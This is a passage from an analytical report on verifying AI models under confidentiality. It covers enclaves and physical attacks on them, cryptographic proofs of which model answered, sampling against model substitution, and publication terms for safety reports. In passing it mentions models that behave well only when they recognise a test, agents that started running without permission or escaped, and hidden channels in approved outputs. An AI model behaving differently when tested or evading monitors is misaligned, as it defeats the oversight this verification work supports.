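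Reading activations takes more time because of how the processor and GPU communicate. The processor normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token, then uses a single command to have the GPU replay them. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one by one, and the enclave adds a small delay to each.

The percentages understate how much slower the whole job becomes. In Tinfoil's more detailed timings, a job took 0.445 seconds with neither the enclave nor the tool and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long. The tool alone raised the time to 1.567 seconds, so most of the increase would have occurred without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a tool designed for enclaves could avoid some of the delay by turning off replay only for the layers under study.

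Trask and colleagues used a single GPU. They say that frontier models will need encrypted clusters of many machines, which they plan to try next.

### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of things that can leak a secret, but not to zero. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford group that built a private chat system, sums up its own assumptions as "in Jensen and Lisa We Trust", referring to the heads of NVIDIA and AMD.

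| What both sides trust | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | It leaks its keys or certifies a false chip | Repeating the test on another maker's chips |
| The firmware, the chip's built-in software | It contains a flaw, or someone loads a malicious version | Rejecting versions with known flaws |
| The physical site | Someone attaches equipment to the server | Guards, seals and a site the interested party doesn't control |
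| The reviewed code | It has a fault or sends out more than the reviewers realised | Independent review and software that outsiders can rebuild |

Repeating a test on chips from two makers makes the result harder to forge, because a cheat would have to defeat both. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also puts the secrets in two places, and a flaw in either chip can expose them.

Firmware is hard to check because its source code is usually secret. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD chips checked updates to their internal instructions that could have let an attacker load a malicious update, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

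Faults in the surrounding code may be more common. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a security review of a system that uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to summarise private messages. The review found 28 issues, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers get around the privacy protections. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has far more security engineers than most verifiers do, so a verifier that builds its own enclave system should expect faults too and pay for an outside review.

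*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still adds a significant layer of defence. For an AI audit, that supports using enclaves to supplement rather than replace contracts, export limits and vetted staff.

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. SC Media reported that attackers could use inexpensive electronics to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Two similar attacks published earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

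TEE.fail broke both main guarantees of secure enclaves. An attacker could obtain secrets the enclave was supposed to protect and forge an attestation, so that software running outside any enclave appeared to be inside one. SecurityWeek explains that NVIDIA's system was affected because its GPUs rely on an enclave on the main processor. In the demonstration, work run on a GPU without protection still passed NVIDIA's checks.

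Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are not designed to stop such physical attacks, and that the research did not change this position. AMD said the same and planned no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers. The post adds that Intel can't fix the weakness in its memory encryption by updating the chip's internal instructions.

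The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents space from a large cloud company, whose staff are unlikely to attack the bank's data. It is less reassuring when one party to an audit controls the building, because a developer that hosts the enclave could read the verifier's questions or fake the attestation, and a verifier that hosts it could steal the model's weights.

Stolen weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, while a developer that attacked its own server to read a test would gain little and face disgrace if an employee revealed the attack. Developers will therefore probably insist on hosting the server, and verifiers will often accept. If a government or an insurer relies heavily on the result, the parties could keep the server in a data centre that neither controls and each put seals on it. The Huawei centre is a partial precedent, because British security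 teams and Huawei each approved its building.

### When the approved program reveals too much

A secret can leak even if nobody attacks the enclave. Suppose both sides approve a program that asks a model 500 secret questions and returns ten average scores of four bytes each. Part of the verifier's code is redacted. The approved list of functions stops the redacted code from using the network but doesn't control what it writes into the scores. The redacted code could hide a fact about the model in their last digits, and the attestation would still be valid because the enclave ran the program both sides approved.

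Rounding the scores released from an enclave limits how much confidential information they can leak. A score in whole percentage points has 101 possible values and carries less than seven bits, so ten scores carry at most 67 bits, or about eight characters. Ten scores therefore can't encode a sentence describing a training method, but they can encode the model's hidden dimension.

Repeated runs can defeat even a strict limit on the output of each run. If a program returns only "yes" or "no" but lets the verifier choose a new hidden question each time, 14 runs can identify any whole number from 1 to 16,384. The developer should therefore limit the total output of all runs, including those by other verifiers who might share what they learn.

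The verifier's questions can also leak through the test results. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail whenever a question mentions a certain toxin. If the developer sees an unusually low score, it learns that the test covers that toxin. Sending the results only to the verifier, as in AVERI's test, prevents this until the verifier reports them.

The parties can reduce these risks by fixing the output format in advance and letting a neutral reviewer read both sides' hidden code. But a very restricted output makes a surprising result hard to investigate. If the output shows that the model gave dangerous help on three of the 500 questions, the developer will want to see those answers to correct the fault, and the answers will largely reveal the questions.

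If the verifier has other questions, it can give the three questions to the developer and stop using them. MLCommons keeps reserve questions for AILuminate to replace old ones. A verifier with only a few dozen expert questions about biological weapons may instead have to describe the fault in general terms, which makes it harder for the developer to fix.

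## Cryptographic proofs about a hidden model

A verifier can examine a model thoroughly and still not know whether customers get the same one. The Huawei centre had this problem with source code for years. Attestation can show that the two match with little loss of speed, but only if people trust the chip maker and whoever controls the building. Cryptographic proofs don't need that trust. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of its weights, and can later prove that those exact weights produced a given answer without revealing them.

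*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether an earlier test result still applies. Developers could also benefit, since a failed proof could alert them to tampering by an insider.

### A model with two weights

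A toy model shows the principle. It multiplies its two inputs by secret weights, 5 and 4, and adds the results. Everyone agrees to use the public numbers 2 and 3, and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 47.

1. The developer picks a secret random number for each weight, 6 and 9. For the first weight it calculates 2^5 × 3^6, which leaves a remainder of 16. For the second it calculates 2^4 × 3^9, which leaves 28. It publishes 16 and 28 as its commitment.
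2. A verifier sends the inputs 2 and 1. The model's answer is 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 14. The developer combines its random numbers in the same way, 6 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 21, and sends both results.
3. The verifier combines the published numbers, 16^2 × 28^1, and gets a remainder of 24. From the developer's reply it calculates 2^14 × 3^21, which also leaves 24, so it accepts the answer.

The check works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the published numbers combine in the same way as the weights behind them. If the developer secretly replaced the weight 4 with 6, the model would answer 16, and the developer would need a different second number to make the check give 24. With numbers this small, it could try all 23 possibilities and find that 10 works. Real systems use numbers so large that no known computer could finish the search.

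From the answer alone, the verifier learns that twice the first weight plus the second is 14. Twenty-three pairs of weights fit (weights 23 apart count as the same here), and the proof doesn't reveal which pair is right. A second query with inputs 1 and 1 would return 9, and the verifier could then work out both weights. The proof hides everything except the answers, so it can't prevent the answers from leaking information about the weights.

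A proof system for a language model turns the model's whole calculation into equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws its random points from about 2^124 possibilities, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the system proves that each result appears in a table of correct values.

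### Zero-knowledge proofs and their relatives

The toy developer gave a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the secret except that the statement is true. Cryptographers have two other main ways to compute on secret data.

| Method | Who learns what | What people must trust | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer sees the questions. The verifier sees the answers and learns that the committed weights produced them | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The number of operations in the model's calculation |
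| Computation on encrypted data (homomorphic encryption) | The verifier encrypts its question, and only it can read the answer. The developer sees neither | The encryption, and the developer's word that it ran the right model | The number of operations, above all long chains of multiplications |
| Joint computation (secure multi-party computation) | Each party holds scrambled pieces of the secrets and learns only the agreed result | That enough of the parties don't pool their pieces | The number of operations and the amount of data the parties exchange |

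Only the zero-knowledge proof establishes the model's identity. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods that keep inputs private do not by themselves give the public a proof that the model ran correctly. But a zero-knowledge proof requires the developer to see the test questions, which is a drawback for verifiers. *Maverick* (2026) tries to provide both privacy and proof by delegating the multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation.

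### From 2024 to FlashProve

South and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. A developer with private weights would run a test of accuracy, bias or safety and publish the score with a proof that anyone could check.

Cryptographic proofs were too slow to be practical for large language models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than ordinary use.

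In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses only about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the work of proving grows with the number of weights used per token, not the total. FlashProve also proves requests in batches after the model has answered and loads the weights piece by piece, so a single GPU is enough.

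*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The developer spends 39 minutes preparing a commitment that covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

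Several competing systems appeared in the same few months. Solberg's Sable proves longer texts but doesn't hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proves only some parts of each calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also relies on samples but works with models as companies run them. The start-up Attestable has published a speed but, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, had released nothing by 12 August that would let outsiders repeat the test.

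| System | Model tested | Proof time | What the proof states | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, on one GPU | By default, that a token is the committed model's top choice to follow a given text | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | That the committed model produced the whole reply, including its random choices and its end | No |
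| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts, without a GPU | That the selected parts of the calculation are correct | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds, on one GPU | By default, that more than half of the computing and more than half of the tokens follow the committed rules | Intended, but the security proof for this version is incomplete |
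| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second, on one GPU | No published proof system | By the company's account |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. That ratio is lower than FlashProve's, but the two aren't comparable because Solberg measured Sable against Sable's own software for running the model, while FlashProve used a standard commercial-grade engine. Solberg also calculates that Sable would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve is the strongest candidate so far for a closed model.

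*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prove the generation of a whole reply, and Lim and Yong built on its software. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. Checking a 12-layer model this way takes about 22 milliseconds.

FlashProve remains a research prototype. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress". According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy it. It is limited to 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, which is far too few for an AI agent that works for hours. Longer texts also require more computation per token, because each token is compared with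 the earlier ones. At 16,384 tokens, these comparisons account for about half of Sable's work.

The team used the proof assistant Lean to check the mathematics behind FlashProve. Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code might still differ, and that nobody has formally checked the program that produces the proofs. A fault in that program shouldn't let a false proof pass, because a separate program checks the proofs. But it could leak information about the weights, which is the risk a developer cares about most.

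### What FlashProve can prove about a test

FlashProve's default statement is narrow, but it suits multiple-choice tests, where each answer is one token. A developer could prove its model's answers to 500 short questions in 21 batches, which would take about 80 minutes on one GPU. The proofs would fill about 9.4 gigabytes, and the verifier could check them in two and a half hours. The expense would be very small compared with the cost of a basic audit.

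Free-form answers are harder to verify. Solberg explains that FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but only against a looser standard than the model's top choice. It also can't show that a reply is complete. If a model gave instructions for a dangerous experiment after two harmless paragraphs, the developer could submit only the harmless paragraphs with a valid proof. Sable's statement prevents this because it covers the rule that ends a reply.

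### Rounding and randomness

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, and a language model's calculations normally don't have one. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 gives 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

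GPUs may change the order of operations depending on how many requests they handle together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one model produced 80 different texts, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

FlashProve, Sable, and Lim and Yong's system avoid this problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a close approximation of the model customers use. On a standard collection of encyclopedia text, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one sample and 9.4% in another. The figure was about 14% for Sable and 15% for Lim and Yong's system. Test scores differ less, with Sable's versions of two newer models scoring within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on knowledge and mathematics tests.

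Such differences would make an honest developer look dishonest. If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. Real replies should match more often, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own wording than to an encyclopedia's, but still too rarely for exact matching to work. The developer could avoid the problem by serving the whole-number version to everyone, though this would reduce quality somewhat. Song instead proves that the original calculation stayed within the limits of normal rounding. This guarantee is weaker, because under his default settings a developer could skip almost half of the computing and still pass.

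Models also usually choose among likely words at random. Without a check on these choices, a developer could run a model repeatedly and send only the answer it liked best. FlashProve doesn't check them. Sable derives them from a number the customer supplies, so the developer can't pick them.

A verifier with access to the weights can instead rerun the model with the same random choices and compare the tokens, which takes much less computation. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. When the provider had secretly compressed the model to four bits per weight, 300 tokens were enough to detect this almost perfectly. The verifier could run this check inside the developer's systems or an enclave, but an ordinary customer couldn't.

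### Proving a small sample

No company will prove every answer at 72 times the normal cost. Proving a sample may be enough, because a developer that regularly substitutes a cheaper model can't know which answers it will have to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling in place of full proofs.

If a developer uses another model for a share *f* of its answers, and a verifier demands proofs for *k* answers chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With *f* at 1% and *k* at 299, the chance is 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%. The table covers a service that gives a million answers, and the calculations use FlashProve's lower overhead figure. The first three rows apply the formula. In the last row, the developer uses another model for only one answer, so a 95% chance of catching it requires proofs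 for 95% of all the answers.

| Share of answers substituted | Proofs needed for a 95% chance of detection | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% |
| One answer in a million | 950,000 | 6,840% |

Sampling is therefore a good deterrent to model substitution on a scale that saves substantial money. If a scheme saves $1 million and has a 95% chance of being discovered, any penalty above about $1.05 million makes its expected return negative. But sampling offers almost no protection against a developer that switches models for one important customer.

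The calculation assumes that the developer learns which answers it must prove only after sending them, and that a refusal counts as a failure. It also assumes that substituted answers would fail the check, which won't always be true of easy questions. Customers could supply the sample by each requesting a proof for about one answer in 3,300. The verifier then wouldn't need to be given everybody's conversations, and the developer couldn't prepare by recognising the verifier's account.

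Lim and Yong sample within a single answer. In their test on the 70-billion-weight model, they always proved the first and last parts and chose three of the other 161 at random, so a single false part among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being caught. Raising that chance to 95% would take 160 independent checks of the same fault.

Their work also shows that a developer can cheat if its own records determine which parts it must prove. It can alter the records and try again until the false part is not selected. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Registering the records before someone else draws the random number prevents this. Song allows for retries by requiring more samples. If half the parts are false, 105 random checks will miss them all with a probability of 2^−105, so even 2^64 attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of success.

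### What a score of 92% leaves open

Suppose a developer proves that its committed model answered 460 of 500 questions correctly. A reader can be confident that those weights produced that score, provided the cryptography and the checking program are sound.

The proof does not show whether the test is good. The questions might be too easy, or the developer might have trained the model on them.

A proof also does not show that the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has the same weights in both situations, so every proof of identity would pass. The developer could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights, by editing its standing instructions or filters. Song's design would expose a change to the hidden instructions, because the commitment includes them.

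Someone also has to establish which product a commitment belongs to. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". A developer could publish one commitment for the tested model and another for the model it sells, and prove true statements about both. The verifier should record the commitment in its report so customers can compare it with the commitment for the model that produces their answers.

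Finally, the developer may have a more dangerous model that it has never committed to. Anthropic suggests that, under an agreement to slow AI development, regulators could use proofs to confirm that computers are answering users' questions. But Song points out that his proof shows only that the developer has a valid record of the calculation, not which machine carried it out. To find an undeclared model, a verifier would still have to account for the developer's computing power.

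## What the verifier may publish

A cryptographic proof can show which model earned a score, but the public learns of most safety findings through a verifier's written report. Because the verifier sees the developer's secrets, its contract usually gives the developer some power over the report's text.

### Five kinds of publication term

| Term | What it permits | What it does to a favourable report |
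|---|---|---|
| Veto | The developer can stop the whole report from appearing | Readers don't know how many unfavourable reports the developer stopped |
| Editorial control | The developer can change the wording, including the conclusions | The favourable words may be the developer's |
| Redaction right | The developer can remove non-public information but can't rewrite the rest | The conclusion is the verifier's, but readers may be unable to check it |
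| Right to comment | The developer sees a draft and suggests changes, and the verifier decides | Little, unless the developer talks the verifier out of a sound criticism |
| Right to disclose redaction | The verifier can tell readers that the developer removed something, and sometimes how much it mattered | Readers know which conclusions rest on missing evidence |

A made-up example shows how much these terms matter. Suppose readers think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a verifier writes favourable reports on 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the verifier publishes every report unedited, a favourable report raises the probability that the model is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%.

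A veto doesn't change that figure if the developer hires only one verifier, because a favourable report would have appeared anyway. It does if the developer hires several and releases only the reports it likes. With three verifiers who make mistakes independently, at least one will give a favourable report on 99.9% of safe models and 49% of dangerous ones. The probability that a model with a favourable report is safe is then only 67%, and readers who don't know about the other two verifiers will overestimate it.

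When a developer can veto reports, readers can also learn from the absence of one. If they know that an examination took place but see no report, the probability that the system is safe falls to 11%, assuming the developer blocks every unfavourable report and no others. Verifiers can therefore make a veto more damaging to the developer by announcing their work in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* did this in November for a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

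Editorial control weakens even a single report. If the developer can turn half of the unfavourable reports into favourable ones, the 82% falls to 61%. If it can turn all of them, readers learn nothing and stay at 50%.

A right to redact does not change the 82% figure as long as the verifier can still publish an unwelcome conclusion. But readers can no longer judge whether the verifier is as accurate as they assumed.

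### The terms in 2026

METR published under several sets of terms in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. In September, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for the company's report on the model. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of an internal Anthropic document. The table compares these with METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic and with Apollo's current work at OpenAI.

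| Work | Developer's power | What readers were, or will be, told |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Each company approved which of its non-public facts could appear, and could leave silently before doing so. None could approve the report as a whole | METR noted removals only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR disclosed this and approved the final text |
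| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic could block the review or remove any part of it | Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and METR disclosed the effect |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions |

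The terms did not improve steadily. In May, METR described not needing company approval as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but five months later it published a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they started before Anthropic announced broader access for METR and expect different terms in future.

Anthropic did not use its veto in October, which is reassuring about that review but is weaker evidence of what the company would have done with a damaging one. Readers also had to rely on METR to disclose the veto. Without that disclosure, they would have had no reason to treat the review differently from one that METR controlled completely.

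A company that disliked METR's private findings could have left the May report before approving any of its information, and readers would never have known it had taken part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company left. If the company with the weakest controls were the most likely to leave, the report would make the industry look better than it is.

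### Redactions in METR's reports

A redaction can be anything from a trivial cut to the loss of the main evidence. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said it left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions.

Much more was removed from the November assessment of Anthropic. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

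A table of the subjects a company removed from a verifier's report is more useful than a general warning that something was removed. A reader given only the warning may suspect the worst or ignore it. With the table, she can see which conclusions still have public support and ask the company about the others.

A verifier can also judge the redactions. When Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk in 2025, it gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, according to METR's full review. METR (2025) concluded that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. This gave readers an outside opinion on whether the company was using trade secrecy to hide bad results.

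A summary can conceal more than a redaction because it doesn't show where material was left out. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 risk report. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic summarised instead of publishing. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate. The miscounted survey answer that METR found came from this report, and a reader of the summary could not have noticed the mistake.

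Anthropic planned to revise that report after METR criticised it. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated the changes, with an appendix on the differences. It advised readers to use the first. Publishing both versions is a good safeguard whenever the developer sees a draft, because otherwise a company could fix its report and leave readers with only the milder review.

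### Restraint that no contract requires

Verifiers may also hold back for reasons outside their publication terms. METR wrote in its May report that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

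Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing, but it is unclear whether METR would have applied the same standard to one that flattered a company. METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. Its candour helps readers, but it also confirms that a company can influence a report without using any contractual right. An observer saw "independence by permission" in Meta's election studies, and the phrase applies here too.

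Rules set in advance would reduce this pressure. If every assessment had to include the same kinds of results for each company, METR would not have to decide case by case whether a comparison was worth damaging its relationship with a company.

### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Under the terms of Apollo's agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is better than an unrestricted right, but a fact can be both confidential and embarrassing. For example, knowing the rate at which OpenAI's monitors miss misconduct might help an attacker, and publishing it might also make the company look careless. The two sides could disagree in good faith about which concern prompted a request, and a neutral referee would help settle the dispute.

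Under a separate rule in the agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs, but otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers misremember things, and a verifier shouldn't publish a rumour as a finding. But the rule gives the company a say over the evidence it controls least, since staff often know things that nobody wrote down. It could also expose the engineer, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it wanted confirmed.

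If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that a relevant statement existed, but not what it was. Apollo calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. The right is most useful if Apollo is specific. Readers learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about whether monitoring was continuous" than from "some information was unavailable".

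### Whether a conclusion informs without its evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a serious objection. Even if a verifier has seen everything in a company, its access proves nothing to people who can't see what it saw.

One reply is that people often rely on experts' conclusions. Investors read an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers, and in the earlier example a verdict alone raised the probability of safety from 50% to 82%. Anthropic makes a similar case for outside evaluators, who can see material it can't publish and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

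The case for relying on an expert's opinion is strongest when the expert has a known record and someone can check the work. Auditors issue thousands of opinions, courts can hold them liable, and regulators can inspect their working papers. AI verifiers have published few assessments, and it may take years to learn which of their judgements about catastrophic risk were right.

It also works better for simple facts than for interpretation. If METR reported that a filter was off on 12 of 40 servers, readers would mainly have to trust METR to count honestly. The November assessment required much more judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can't tell whether another competent team might have read it differently.

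Cotra accepts that scientists will generally have to trust verifiers not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust verifiers' judgement on hard scientific questions. Her example is her team's report on OpenAI's escaped agents, which described the methods but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

Cotra gives two further reasons for publishing evidence. Scientists outside the industry would be exposed to a disaster but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they might weigh safety against speed differently. Rival developers also rely on each other's public reports to improve their alignment training and monitoring, because they find it hard to exchange detailed information privately for social and legal reasons.

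This last benefit is close to the harm Anthropic wants to avoid, since the company redacted evidence because rivals might use it. For some subjects, the benefit and the harm can be separated. A detailed account of why a monitor failed would mostly help other companies make their models safer, while details of how to speed up a training run would mostly help them catch up. Research acceleration is a hard case, because the evidence of danger consists largely of facts about how the company improves its models so quickly.

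A conclusion published without supporting details gives readers some information, but less than a company might like to think, and least on questions where experts disagree. It is a reasonable basis for deciding that a subject deserves urgent investigation, but a poor one for deciding that no investigation is needed.

### The House of Commons asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to challenge the November redactions. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply the complete report or explain each redaction.

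Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redactions had removed highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. She said the company could not provide the full report or the omitted information. She accepted the main objection to the redactions, that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

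White's letter gave one general reason for all the redactions. If Faisal's account of the request is right, Anthropic answered neither part of it. The company could have explained the redactions by category without revealing much, for example by separating figures for computing power from descriptions of training methods.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public domain, but argued that it did not rule out confidential disclosure to a committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by Friday 11 December, a new deadline that had not yet arrived as of 5 December.

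The second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds White gave. A rival gains nothing from a document that only a few members of Parliament read, unless it leaks. Anthropic would have to argue that the committee can't keep the document confidential, or that it doesn't need the evidence.

The first argument is somewhat persuasive. Commons committees can publish the evidence they receive, and parliamentary privilege protects them from being sued for it. In December 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. Byrne's offer of confidentiality is therefore a political promise, and Anthropic would have little legal recourse if the committee broke it.

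The committee has little power to insist. Select committees can formally order people in Britain to produce papers, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and its powers don't extend to company records in San Francisco. If Anthropic refuses again, the likely consequences are bad publicity and perhaps stricter legislation.

### Disclosure in tiers

The dispute suggests that "public or secret" is too simple a choice. Different audiences could receive different versions of the same report.

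| Audience | What it could receive | What it could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | The full report, directly from the verifier | Delay a release or overrule managers | Directors have a duty to the company and may share its interest in secrecy |
| A regulator | The full report and the evidence behind it | Investigate, and impose penalties if the law allows | It may lack experts or legal power |
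| A legislature | A confidential copy, or supervised reading | Question the company and change the law | Members may leak or publish what they read |
| The public | Conclusions, methods, releasable evidence and a list of what is missing | Criticise the verifier and press for action | It can't check the rest |

Each audience needs the report for a different purpose. A board deciding whether to stop a training run needs technical detail within days. The verifier should send it directly to the board, because managers who summarise an unfavourable report may soften it. A legislature deciding whether existing law is adequate has more time and may not need the exact figures that a rival would want.

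A regulator would normally be the best recipient of the full evidence, since it can hire specialists and the law can bind them to secrecy. The European Commission might be able to demand the report if the Commission needed it to judge Anthropic's compliance with the AI Act. Britain has no AI regulator with a comparable power, which helps explain why a parliamentary committee is asking for the report itself.

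Britain already uses tiered disclosure in overseeing its intelligence services. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material and reports publicly. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can have it leave out material that would harm the services' work, but the law requires the committee to state whether this has happened. AI verifiers must negotiate the right to disclose redactions, which the committee has by law.

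Anthropic and Byrne's committee could adapt this model. Members and a technical adviser could read the report in a room without taking a copy, and agree beforehand on what they could publish. Someone could still remember a key number, so Anthropic could show the few most valuable figures only to the adviser.

Alternatively, Britain's AI Security Institute could read the full report and tell the committee whether the redactions were justified and whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. White's letter praises Anthropic's work with the institute, so the company already trusts it to some extent. But the institute is part of the government the committee is supposed to scrutinise, and the committee would still be relying on someone else's conclusion.

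Two easy additions would make any redaction arrangement more credible. METR could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the unredacted report, so that anyone who later received a copy could confirm that nobody had changed it. The parties could also set a date for reviewing each redaction, because a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years.

One danger of tiered reports is that a company may argue the public no longer needs to see much once a regulator and a board have read the full version. The public version should therefore include everything except what there is a specific reason to keep secret, regardless of who else has the rest.

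### When a verifier needs to warn people

Nondisclosure terms matter most if a verifier finds a danger that the developer won't address. Suppose a verifier finds that a model on the market gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and the developer disputes the result. The finding is non-public information, so a broad redaction right would let the developer remove it from the report, and a confidentiality clause could stop the verifier from mentioning it elsewhere.

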